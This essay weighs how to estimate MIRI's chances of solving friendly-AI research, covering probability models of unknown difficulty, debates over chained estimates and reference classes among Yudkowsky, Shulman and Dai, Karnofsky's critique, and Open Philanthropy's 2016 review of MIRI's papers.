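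He assumed that a problem has a threshold. Once people have spent that much effort they have solved it, and before then they have nothing. If you don't know the threshold even to the nearest power of ten, you can spread your belief evenly over the powers of ten that seem possible. If x is the least effort that could be enough, and y is the most that could be necessary, then

P(solved by the time total effort reaches z) = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

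Suppose the problem might take anything from $1 million to $1 trillion to solve, a range of six powers of ten. Doubling the total spending then adds log 2 ÷ log 1,000,000, or about 5 percentage points, to the chance of success. The gain is the same whether the total goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion, although the second step costs a thousand times as much. So an extra dollar is worth far more on a neglected problem.

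The width of the range matters less than one might expect. Someone who thinks it covers only three powers of ten gets 10% from a doubling instead of 5%.

Failure also changes the estimate. If researchers have already spent $10 million without success, the total cost of solving the problem must lie in the five remaining powers of ten, so doubling the spending gives a 6% chance of success. If the problem might be impossible, that chance must be multiplied by the probability that the problem can be solved.

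The next step for a donor is to compare outcomes with and without the extra work, as Cotton-Barratt did in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). MIRI makes the difference to whether the research succeeds only if the threshold lies between what everyone else will spend and what they and MIRI will spend together. Suppose that others will have spent $100 million by the time it matters, and MIRI adds $50 million. With five powers of ten left, the chance that the threshold falls in that gap is log₁₀ 1.5 ÷ 5, or about 3.5%. If the others spend $10 billion instead, the chance falls to about 0.04%.

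MIRI is equally good at research in both cases, but its chance of mattering differs by a factor of about 80. Yudkowsky's remark about pulling on a rope that few others are pulling is right on this model. But MIRI's chance depends on how many people are working on the problem by the time AI arrives, and Shulman expected many more to join as AI came closer.

A's view also looks more ambitious in the model than in the table. A thinks there is a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that others fail and MIRI succeeds. With five powers of ten left, that would require MIRI to do about 4.6 times as much relevant work as everybody else combined. B's 0.2% would require MIRI to do only about 2% as much as everybody else.

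A critic could object that the model treats everyone's work as interchangeable. If most other researchers are working on the wrong thing, as Yudkowsky believed, their money hardly counts, and MIRI might be doing most of the relevant work. Cotton-Barratt admitted that resources are not all alike. He thought this would not change the answer much, but for MIRI it could change it a great deal.

He mentioned other limits. People may know they are nowhere near a solution, in which case a little more effort today achieves almost nothing. Nearly all the difficulty may also lie in one part of the problem, so solving the other parts would help only a little. Someone impressed by MIRI's early theorems would have to consider whether they came from the easy parts.

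The even spread reflects ignorance about the problem, and real knowledge should replace it when somebody has it. It gives a useful starting point of a few percent per doubling, and anyone who gives a much higher or lower number should be able to say what they know that justifies it.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Yudkowsky distrusted this way of estimating. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he used the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and arrived at about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74%, and Trump later won the nomination.

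Yudkowsky saw three errors that people usually make when they estimate a probability in stages. They do not really condition on the earlier stages, because it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned if those surprising events had already happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, as when ten stages at 80% each multiply to only 11%.

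Forgetting to condition can distort an estimate of MIRI's chances in either direction. It made the estimate too high in the example of the easy and hard problems, and it would make the estimate too low if success in research made adoption more likely.

Moderate guesses can also make an estimate too low or too high. When Yudkowsky watched Salamon's talk, he was suspicious of her moderate numbers and thought the chance of AI ever arriving should be well above 80%. Raising both of her 80% figures to 95% only changes her answer from 7.7% to 10.8%. But if B is right that MIRI has a 2% chance of solving the problem, someone who avoids extreme numbers and writes 20% makes the result ten times too high. Anyone who answers "about 50%" to all four questions gets about 6%, which is more than A's estimate and hundreds of times B's.

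Yudkowsky's complaint about other routes seems to me the strongest, and he had already made a version of it to Shulman in 2013. He predicted that if MIRI won, Shulman would point out that it had won by route X after Yudkowsky had spent years recommending Y. Yudkowsky would reply that he would never have found X if he had given up on the problem.

Leaving out a route to success matters most when the chain gives a very low estimate. Suppose A and B both give a 1% chance that MIRI makes the difference in some way the chain leaves out, perhaps by alarming a government at the right moment. A's estimate rises from 5.4% to about 6.4% and B's from 0.018% to about 1%, so the gap between them shrinks from a factor of 300 to about 6. B's very low figure therefore reflects B's judgement that MIRI can't matter in any other way more than B's judgement of its mathematics.

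Allowing for unlisted routes can also inflate an estimate. Someone who thinks of 20 independent ways for MIRI to save the world and gives each a 3% chance of working ends up with a 46% chance that at least one works. MIRI might also do harm by routes that nobody has thought of.

Others defended chains. Jeff Kaufman, whose calculation about cryonics Yudkowsky had called an egregious example of the fallacy, answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that it would take many more examples to show whether the method helps or hurts. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will get through each step on the way to a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final number. A participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, said its top forecasters used such chains all the time. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) nevertheless argues that the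 method gives systematically low answers, and its author was about 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

Businesses and forecasters soon find out whether their estimates were right, and can correct their habits. Nobody estimating MIRI's chances gets that feedback, so the good record of chained estimates elsewhere is only weak evidence that they work for MIRI.

Leaving a factor out of an estimate implicitly sets it to 100%. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* uses very few factors. It assumes a 10% risk from AI and supposes that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who could be persuaded to take safety seriously. Dividing 0.1 × 0.3 by the papers' total cost of $10 million gives a reduction in risk of three in a billion per dollar.

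With seven billion people alive, this comes to about 21 lives saved per dollar (the post says a little over two, which looks like a slip). Its writer rightly found the result suspiciously large. The calculation assumes that every persuaded researcher removes a proportional share of the danger, and that nobody else would have persuaded them. The chain now leaves out both need and adoption, and readers can't tell this from the final number alone.

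A list of factors also lets other people spot biases that would be hard to see in a single overall number. Shulman noticed that Yudkowsky's opinions on many separate questions, from the difficulty of AI to the competence of other institutions, nearly all pointed towards a greater role for Yudkowsky himself. Most people's answers were more mixed. Shulman granted that some of the questions were connected, but he still found the coincidence suspicious. Kaas, whose writing was funded by MIRI, also expected organisations to overestimate their own effectiveness.

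So it seems better to write the chain out, keep it short, add a line for routes that nobody has listed, and then compare the product with a direct guess. If the two differ widely, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can start looking for the error in the individual factors.

### Models with other people's numbers

Some researchers have published models so that others can enter their own figures. Michael Dickens built a spreadsheet for comparing ways of doing good, which he described in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*. He started from a prior distribution, which describes how effective such projects usually are, and let stronger evidence move the estimate further from it. He intended the model partly to help people understand where they disagree most strongly.

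In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied his model of unknown difficulty to AI safety as a whole. He compared extra work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with extra work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. He expressed the value of the first relative to the second as the product of three ratios, and collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

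| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon ÷ chance that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon ÷ relevance if it comes later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on safety if AI comes later ÷ total if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, even though the researchers mostly thought an early arrival was much less likely. If arrival were early, far fewer people would have had time to work on the problem, so each one would count for more. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, work aimed at the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable.

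The researchers' estimates varied widely, which the medians don't show. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153, about 1,300 times as much. Each of these extremes may combine estimates from different researchers. But even among these researchers, who worked at one institute and filled in the same model, Cotton-Barratt found that replacing one person's estimates with another's could be enough to reverse the conclusion.

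## Weighing track records against knowledge of the project

When people's guesses about the parts of an estimate vary this much, another approach is to ask how often similar efforts have succeeded. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate for the new one. Psychologists call this the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which starts from the details of the project itself.

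Forecasts based on track records (the outside view) are often more accurate than forecasts based on knowledge of the project. *Blind Empiricism*, a chapter of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), describes a 2002 study in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping. People who gave detailed plans of where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Similarly, students who expected to finish an assignment ten days early finished one day early, which is when they said they had finished in the past.

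In 2013 Shulman, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether other people's track records should still govern an estimate of MIRI's chances, given that building a friendly AI, unlike a familiar task such as Christmas shopping, has never been done.

### Success that people can predict

Shulman argued in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that base rates need not be crude. He wanted to combine many kinds of evidence about a person, and thought this could justify very high expectations. His example was Mark Zuckerberg before Facebook, who had the most potential as an entrepreneur of anyone Shulman knew, judging by his intelligence, ambition and achievements. Shulman estimated that Zuckerberg's expected wealth from starting companies was in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

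In British politics, Shulman pointed to people who went to Eton, took a first-class degree in politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, led the Oxford Union and then became junior party advisers. He thought objective facts like these took a person most of the way to becoming prime minister, measured in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), so one in 10 million and one in a million are about as far apart as one in 1,000 and one in 100. Suppose a random baby has a one-in-10-million chance of becoming prime minister and the Oxford graduate has a one-in-100 chance. The graduate's chance is 100,000 times higher, but he will almost certainly not become prime minister. Similarly, the abilities of MIRI's staff could raise its chances enormously and still leave them small.

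Shulman could believe that a young star in science had a good chance of doing work worthy of a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. He would need much stronger evidence to expect that person to do it ten times, since nobody ever has. He thought MIRI's plan called for something like this, because a small team would have to make many major discoveries and combine them into a working AI before the rest of the world built one.

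If a project needs ten independent discoveries, a team must have a 79% chance of making each one to have a 10% chance of making them all. If its chance of making each is 50%, its chance of making all ten is 0.1%. But discoveries by one team are not independent, because each success is evidence of unusual ability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the team is exceptional and has a 95% chance of making each discovery, and that otherwise its chance is 50% each time. Its chance of making all ten is then about 0.7%, mostly because it might be exceptional. If it makes the first five, the chance that it is exceptional rises to 20%, and its chance of making the other five is about 18%.

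Shulman accepted this kind of reasoning. He said that people should attribute repeated successes to ability that is hard to observe, an explanation that, unlike luck, doesn't become exponentially less likely with each success. But he thought MIRI's record did not yet justify a high estimate.

He also thought Yudkowsky's confidence was weak evidence. He wrote that overconfidence is widespread among entrepreneurs, including successful ones. Successful founders often fail at their next company, although their odds are somewhat better than other people's. Overconfidence may help founders keep working, but that doesn't make their beliefs accurate or give anyone else a reason to share them.

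Yudkowsky had failures as well as successes. Among the failures, Shulman listed Flare (a programming language), a theoretical design for an AI, a commercial software project, and a plan to build an AI before "nanowars" in 2015. Shulman did not think Yudkowsky's overall record was exceptional compared with those of other people who had done very well in talent searches as children, especially on verbal tests.

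Commenters disagreed about how much the oldest of these failures should count. One quoted a 1999 statement by Yudkowsky, and another answered that Yudkowsky had since called himself disastrously wrong about many things in that period. The first commenter thought the old errors still gave limited reason to treat his present predictions with more caution. That is reasonable, since changing one's mind does not show that the new opinion is right. People later had a similar argument about his estimates of AI risk. After a long discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, its writer said that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

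### Heroic epistemology

Yudkowsky used "heroic epistemology" to mean keeping one's attention on the problem rather than on whether someone like oneself is entitled to expect success. He said that "antiantiheroic" might be a better word. He was defending ordinary reasoning against a rule he thought his critics followed, that nobody may expect to stand out from their reference class.

He argued that such a rule can't distinguish the unlikely from the impossible. Every even-handed rule he knew of that ruled out anyone building a friendly AI also ruled out Apple and Google. The same rule would have ruled out three to five smaller "impossible" things he had already done. One was writing the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world and using it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

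Yudkowsky also thought working on the hardest part of a problem reveals opportunities that nobody could have listed beforehand. In his experience, plans changed and the slow parts were not the ones he had expected. He worked on friendly AI for years before he could state the tiling problem. An estimate made at the start would have had to include progress he couldn't yet describe.

Another commenter thought standard decision theory already covered this. It can be worth trying something unproven mainly to find out whether it is possible, but anyone who does so should expect to drop it if it isn't working. That justifies trying without being confident of success. It also suggests deciding in advance what would count as failure, which heroic epistemology gives people little reason to do.

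Shulman agreed that people can sometimes stand out from their reference class, but asked what positive evidence there was that MIRI would. This is a good reply, because showing that a high estimate is permissible doesn't give a reason to make one. Shulman added that most people who reason heroically don't achieve heroic feats.

Dai worried that Yudkowsky was justifying his work with a new theory of knowledge that he had invented himself and few people had examined or even understood. Most new ideas are wrong, Dai wrote, and Yudkowsky should be more suspicious of his own. Yudkowsky answered that he was "a reactionary, not an innovator", and that the new idea was that people need a licence to attempt something heroic.

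### Apple, Google and Quixey

Shulman denied that statistics would have ruled out Apple or Google. He thought a forecaster with data on start-ups and the judgement of the best investors could have given the young Apple a medium chance of fairly large success and between a one-in-1,000 and a one-in-100 chance of enormous success. Those odds gave a young person who liked taking risks good reason to join. Google's founders had characteristics that predict success, and they committed fully only after they had an algorithm of great commercial value. Yudkowsky had also chosen both companies as examples after they had succeeded. If 10,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of enormous success, about ten will achieve it even if everyone judged the odds correctly.

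Yudkowsky replied that, if so, he should never see somebody he already knew achieve an "impossible" success. His counterexample was Quixey, a start-up making a search engine for mobile apps, which he had thought was doomed because the idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, told him that it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. By August 2013 Quixey had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible. He considered the matter already settled in Vassar's favour, and concluded that Vassar could identify people like Kagan in advance.

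Shulman had heard Vassar make such predictions about a number of people and projects, most of which did not turn out like Quixey. Yudkowsky had heard him make one about only one other person. They therefore disagreed about how many predictions Vassar had made, a number needed to calculate his success rate.

Quixey did well for a while after this exchange. In March 2015 it raised $60 million at a reported valuation of $540 million, according to Axios' *Behind the fall of Quixey* (2017). But Kagan lost his job as chief executive in April 2016, and the company closed in 2017 after raising more than $130 million. Axios traces Quixey's fall largely to a quarrel with its main investor, Alibaba. Quixey had accepted a loan that let Alibaba veto new investment, and Alibaba used the veto when Quixey needed money. Quixey was also spending heavily, and its technology was late.

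The closure shows that Yudkowsky declared the matter settled too early. Quixey had got further than he expected, but that fell short of the success Vassar had predicted. The closure doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right about the idea, because a good idea can fail after such a quarrel. One company's success or failure is also weak evidence about base rates.

Dai disputed the claim that Yudkowsky's successes ought to surprise people who knew him. Dai and Shulman had both noticed him through an early essay that showed extraordinary verbal ability, so his popular fan-fiction novel did not greatly surprise them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same argument could follow anything he achieved, because the next person he met could say they knew him only because of that achievement. Dai answered that a surprising success should raise one's estimate of a person's chance at tasks of similar difficulty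 that use similar skills, but raise it much less for harder tasks or different skills. By this rule, the fan fiction is good evidence that Yudkowsky can attract mathematicians but weak evidence that he can do the mathematics.

### The record of philosophers

Dai thought the right comparison for Yudkowsky was with philosophers who believe they have the right answer to a problem. He set out the argument in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), in response to Shulman's expectation that a good team would demand a very high standard of proof before trusting its design. The argument goes roughly like this:

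- Any design for a friendly AI makes many philosophical assumptions, and some of them may govern the world for good.
- The team therefore has to get these assumptions completely right.
- Philosophers have often moved in the right direction, but they have fully solved virtually no important problem.
- So the team is very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to many such problems, whatever it believes.

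Yudkowsky had said that the outside view works best for causally similar problems where optimism is rampant and unforeseen trouble is common. Dai adopted this as his standard for when to use the outside view, and asked whether anyone thought philosophy did not fit the description.

One commenter objected that philosophy's record looks bad because solved problems leave the field and become sciences. Another quoted the philosopher David Chalmers in reply. A 2009 survey had asked about 1,000 professional philosophers thirty important questions. On the major ones, those who took a side typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers admitted that current questions are bound to be unsettled and that a fair test would follow the big questions of past centuries, but he predicted that philosophy would still show much less agreement than other fields.

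Dai accepted that some problems had left philosophy, but he thought these were mostly those with answers people could check by proof or experiment. The problems in a friendly AI did not seem to him to have such answers. The objector replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy. That weakens Dai's argument somewhat, but a team that has to get many problems right can't count on all of them being easy.

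Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page once somebody had cleared up the confusion. Dai pointed out that the answer to P versus NP, an open problem about which problems computers can solve quickly, is a single yes or no, but justifying it is hard. He knew of no way to justify a philosophical answer except to try for a long time to find flaws in it and fail.

Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison. Philosophers who couldn't agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", who thought, talked and approached problems in ways he never would. He would worry more about the failures of someone like Gary Drescher, who had reached the same view of free will. Dai asked who else belonged in this class, and noted that the people who first developed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had missed problems that others found later. Drescher was also unconvinced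 by an idea about decisions that Dai considered a step in the right direction.

Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and believe they were right, and this worried him more than the chance that MIRI would find no answers and waste its donors' money. Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved the problem of what morality is, but Dai had found the solution totally unsatisfactory. So the record of philosophers both lowers the estimated chance of success and raises the estimated chance of harm.

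Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, disagreed with both men. He didn't see why a good outcome required solving hard philosophical problems. People might build an AI that pursues what they would have wanted if they had thought for longer, and leave the philosophy for later. He argued that there are usually many ways to do something, and that it is unlikely they all need the same impossible step. He thought history supported him, since many things have turned out to be possible. Dai replied that each design would have its own hard problems, such as saying exactly what "thought for longer" means. Christiano seems right that Dai's few examples couldn't justify much confidence about every possible design. Those examples are better evidence against MIRI's 2013 plan, which depended on getting the philosophy right.

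### How the choice of class changes the answer

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups as promising as the young Apple, hoping to become giants | Shulman's estimate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Scientists making ten major discoveries | None, according to Shulman | Close to zero |
| Philosophers with a final answer to an important problem | Virtually none, according to Dai | Close to zero |
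| The seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | Mathematicians solved one between 2000 and 2025 | 14% in 25 years |
| Yudkowsky's efforts to teach rationality and find mathematicians | One of at least three worked, according to Shulman | At most 33% |

These classes measure different things. The figure for the Millennium problems is the chance that anybody in the world solves a given one, so a small team's chance would be much lower. Yudkowsky's own projects were far easier than building a friendly AI. All five classes are mainly evidence about whether MIRI finds a solution, which is only one of the four factors in its chance of making the difference.

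A record of no successes also does not mean the chance of success is zero. Laplace's standard rule estimates the chance of success after s successes in n attempts as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If 1,000 philosophers have tried and failed, the next one has about a 0.1% chance. If only one person was similar enough to count, and he failed, the rule gives 33%. Narrowing the class, as Yudkowsky did when he set other philosophers aside, can therefore raise the estimate by a factor of several hundred without any new evidence about the problem.

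Muehlhauser, quoted by Dai, suggested avoiding an arbitrary choice by using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance and then adjusting the result using the inside view. Suppose someone gives the philosophers a weight of 50% and a success rate of 0.1%, the start-ups a weight of 30% and a rate of one in 300, and the Millennium problems a weight of 20% and a rate of one in seven. The weighted average is about 3%, and roughly 95% of it comes from the Millennium problems. Halving their weight would nearly halve the average, while doubling the philosophers' success rate would barely change it. Because the average depends mostly on the weight given to the most favourable class, two people could follow Muehlhauser's method and still disagree widely.

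In the 2013 discussion, roystgnr suggested another reference class and doubted that theory would arrive before practice. roystgnr's example was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long tried to prove that the equations always have smooth solutions. roystgnr expected engineers to simulate large flows in full detail before anyone found such a proof, and for the same reason expected an unfriendly AI to arrive before a friendly one.

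Navier–Stokes is one of the Millennium problems, and the table's base rate for these problems comes from human mathematicians. Using that rate as a forecast assumes that humans will go on doing the work. If 10,000 AI agents worked on such a problem for 88 hours, they would put in 880,000 hours in total, about as many as 440 people work in a year. One solution in 25 years of human work is weak evidence of what those agents would achieve.

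Such a case would support Yudkowsky's view that reference classes fail when the causes change. But it wouldn't make MIRI's 2013 team look more likely to succeed, since anyone with enough computers could try the same thing. It fits better with Shulman's argument that AI systems would help other people solve the problem.

Dai's argument would also still hold, because a computer can check a proof about fluids, but nobody knows how to check an answer in philosophy that way. roystgnr was right about the order of events in AI itself, because companies have built powerful AI systems without the theory that MIRI was looking for.

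### *Inadequate Equilibria* and its critics

In his 2017 book, Yudkowsky tried to explain when a person can expect to do better than the experts. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) illustrates his starting point with a $20 note on the floor of Grand Central Station. If the note has been there for a week, something must be wrong with it, because otherwise one of the thousands of people passing by would have picked it up. For the same reason, an amateur shouldn't expect to find an underpriced share. But this reasoning fails where nobody gains by correcting a mistake. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was keeping too little money in circulation, and many investors seemed to agree. The bankers would have risked their reputations by changing course and gained little if it worked. When the bank changed its policy, the economy improved.

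The book applies this to research with a simple model in which a project needs both an academic who wants citations and a funder who wants to do good. A project that would do enormous good but bring few citations can go undone for years, until a researcher arrives who doesn't mind forgoing them. MIRI could fill that role. If so, the lack of other people working on friendly AI is no sign that the work is worthless. But this leaves open whether anyone can solve the problem, as roystgnr had said about neglect in 2013.

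In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works better for tasks like Christmas shopping. He thought it fails in new situations with different causes, where people play "reference class tennis", each insisting that their own comparison is the right one. Deciding which similarities matter then requires a theory of how the thing works. He described a founder who expected his company to grow no larger than the average company in a related industry, and who thought that reasoning from how many people might benefit was too close to fantasy. Yudkowsky thought the average was a poor guide because the founder's product had different customers and little direct competition.

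Sarah Constantin, in a comment on the chapter, sympathised with the founder. She agreed that nobody can work without any theory, but she wouldn't bet a company on a chain of reasoning she didn't trust. She reasons her way through computer programs because she is good at them, but when she sets her prices as a freelancer, she guesses and then finds out what people will pay. Her comment suggests that people should rely on the inside view in fields where it has served them well before. The 2013 argument did not include this test, and nobody had such a record in building friendly AI.

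Reviewers of the book were divided on this point. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, called it one of the finest things Yudkowsky had written and praised its account of how bureaucracies fail. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor, in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), agreed that people misuse the outside view to reject theory, but thought Yudkowsky went "a bit overboard" in attacking the outside view. The reviewer also thought Yudkowsky's complaints about reference class tennis showed too much confidence that he understood his opponents.

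In *Hero Licensing*, a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky (2017) returns to his fan fiction, imagining a conversation in 2010 between himself and a sceptic called Pat Modesto. The story later became the most reviewed of more than 500,000 works of Harry Potter fan fiction on one website, and drew at least one Olympiad gold medallist to MIRI's workshops. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives success on this scale a 10% chance, while Pat considers 0.1% generous. Yudkowsky says that he is "walking outside" any reference class Pat might choose, meaning that he draws no conclusions about himself from it, but he admits that this doesn't guarantee success.

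The outcome was 100 times as likely on Yudkowsky's figure of 10% as on Pat's figure of 0.1%. Even if it had been the only success in five such attempts, the result would be about 66 times as likely on Yudkowsky's figure. This would be strong evidence against Pat's estimate, except that Yudkowsky invented Pat and wrote down both figures after the story had succeeded. Shulman, a real critic, held a different view from Pat's. He said he had known beforehand that people liked Yudkowsky's fiction, and had himself argued for recruiting Olympiad medallists. The success is therefore little evidence against Shulman's way of estimating.

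Even if Yudkowsky was right to trust his own knowledge of the project, most of his donors didn't have that knowledge. In 2013, Dai had already said he thought a typical donor had almost no inside view and would have to rely on reference classes. Dai himself, using his own inside view, gave MIRI's team a low chance of success.

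## Having outsiders review the research

A donor with no inside view of MIRI's research can rely on a published review by someone with more time or technical knowledge, and decide how far to trust it. Holden Karnofsky published such a review in 2012 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grant-maker that he then directed, published another, using a panel of computer scientists. The reviewers also published their reasons, so readers can see where they disagreed with MIRI and with one another.

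### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed MIRI by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI donor and founding engineer of Skype, and they edited the record together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky asked whether MIRI had produced papers or tools that would help make AI safe. Tallinn thought MIRI's main contribution was pointing out the problem, but he wanted it to try building tools. Karnofsky compared building them now to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn put the chance of everyone dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and thought doing nothing would be much worse than starting too early.

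Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough. He said the bomb might look very different from what people expected, and the actions meant to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

Karnofsky wanted a way to judge MIRI's team. He suggested that people with unusual insight into AI should be able to produce something commercially useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn answered that nobody demands other uses from a cure for a terminal disease. But Karnofsky wanted the by-product as evidence that the team could solve the main problem. Tallinn could offer only his impression, as a programmer, that MIRI's staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

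A year later Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not recommend MIRI. He had three main objections:

- An AI built to pursue a "friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
- MIRI had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. A very capable AI could likewise report what various actions would lead to and leave the choice to people.
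- MIRI's work mattered only in a very specific scenario. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He gave no overall figure for MIRI's chances. If his two 90% figures are independent, the chance that the distinction matters and a friendly design then works is below 1%.

Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements. He thought its staff believed they were more rational than other people, and he saw no good evidence that they were. He would have been very wary of funding it even if he had fully accepted its mission. He also thought MIRI was likely to increase the risk, since it encouraged people to build agents, which act on their own conclusions, rather than tools. He suggested that donors worried about existential catastrophe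 put their money in a fund for later use.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, accepted many of the complaints about past management. He thought the other objections were wrong, but that MIRI had never answered them clearly in writing. He agreed that friendly AI was very hard to build, but replied that unfriendly AI was almost certain if nobody tried. So Karnofsky's first objection counted against MIRI only if tool AI was a better route.

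Yudkowsky argued that an AI that only makes plans is not much safer than one that acts, because it still needs a model of the world and a way to find its user within that model, and getting these right takes the same skills as making an agent friendly. A commenter who managed computer systems added that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act without him. AI companies have done much the same with language models, which at first only answered questions and now also carry out long tasks on their own. Karnofsky foresaw that some people would want agents, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop them, not a theory of friendliness.

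Conversations with MIRI nevertheless helped persuade Open Philanthropy to look into the risks from AI and later to make reducing them one of its main causes. By 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues thought the cause was an outstanding one, but they still doubted MIRI's research.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. All were from MIRI's "Agent Foundations" agenda, theoretical work on how an ideal AI would reason and make decisions.

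Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, and two of them read each of the four papers. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, although its figures for the separate papers add up to only seven people. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

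Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the three finished papers, the first three in this table.

| Result | Subject | Outside reviewers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | A proof checker that can reason about proof checkers like itself | One, who called it an important milestone | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" |
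| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements that respect logic | Two, neither much impressed | Slightly below typical |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Predictions when the right answers may arrive very late | Two, both critical | Slightly below typical |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | A theory of approximate answers to hard problems | Two; reviews very mixed overall | Not published |
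| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Probabilities that respect logic and also learn from patterns | None | Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation |

The first paper addresses the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an AI from proving that a successor as strong as itself can be trusted. The paper's program allows a chain of such proofs of any chosen length, but each extra link requires a stronger mathematical assumption. The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project right away.

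Both advisers doubted that the obstacle would be a problem for real AI systems. One still thought the case for the paper was strong if MIRI's assumptions held, and considered it about as promising as other safety research. The other expected AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and thought there were easier ways around the obstacle. They had similar views of the problem but rated the paper differently because they judged it against different ideas of what safety research usually achieves.

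The two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* disagreed more sharply. One thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive them in a day or two. The first listed nine earlier works on learning with delayed feedback and pointed out that a theorem from 2013 already covered some unbounded delays. The second knew of no other paper that considered unbounded delays. Because the reviewers differed about what the field had already published, a donor shouldn't put much weight on either one's opinion of the paper's novelty.

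Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers generally found MIRI's work nontrivial but unimpressive, though the first paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy and its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It considered the second conclusion especially tentative.

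The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Ten of those years have passed and the most capable AI systems use deep learning, so the scenario the advisers were pessimistic about is now the most important one.

### MIRI's objections

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares how he thought they would go, and he later published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He gave *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8% chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer, *Inductive Coherence* 20%, and the proof-checking paper 10%. The proof-checking paper got the warmest outside review. Soares was right that the other two would excite few people. He had also said he would be quite surprised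 if anyone found serious technical flaws, but one outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence*, and MIRI posted clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper had not used a standard method, and Soares replied that the paper included an example constructed to show that method failing.

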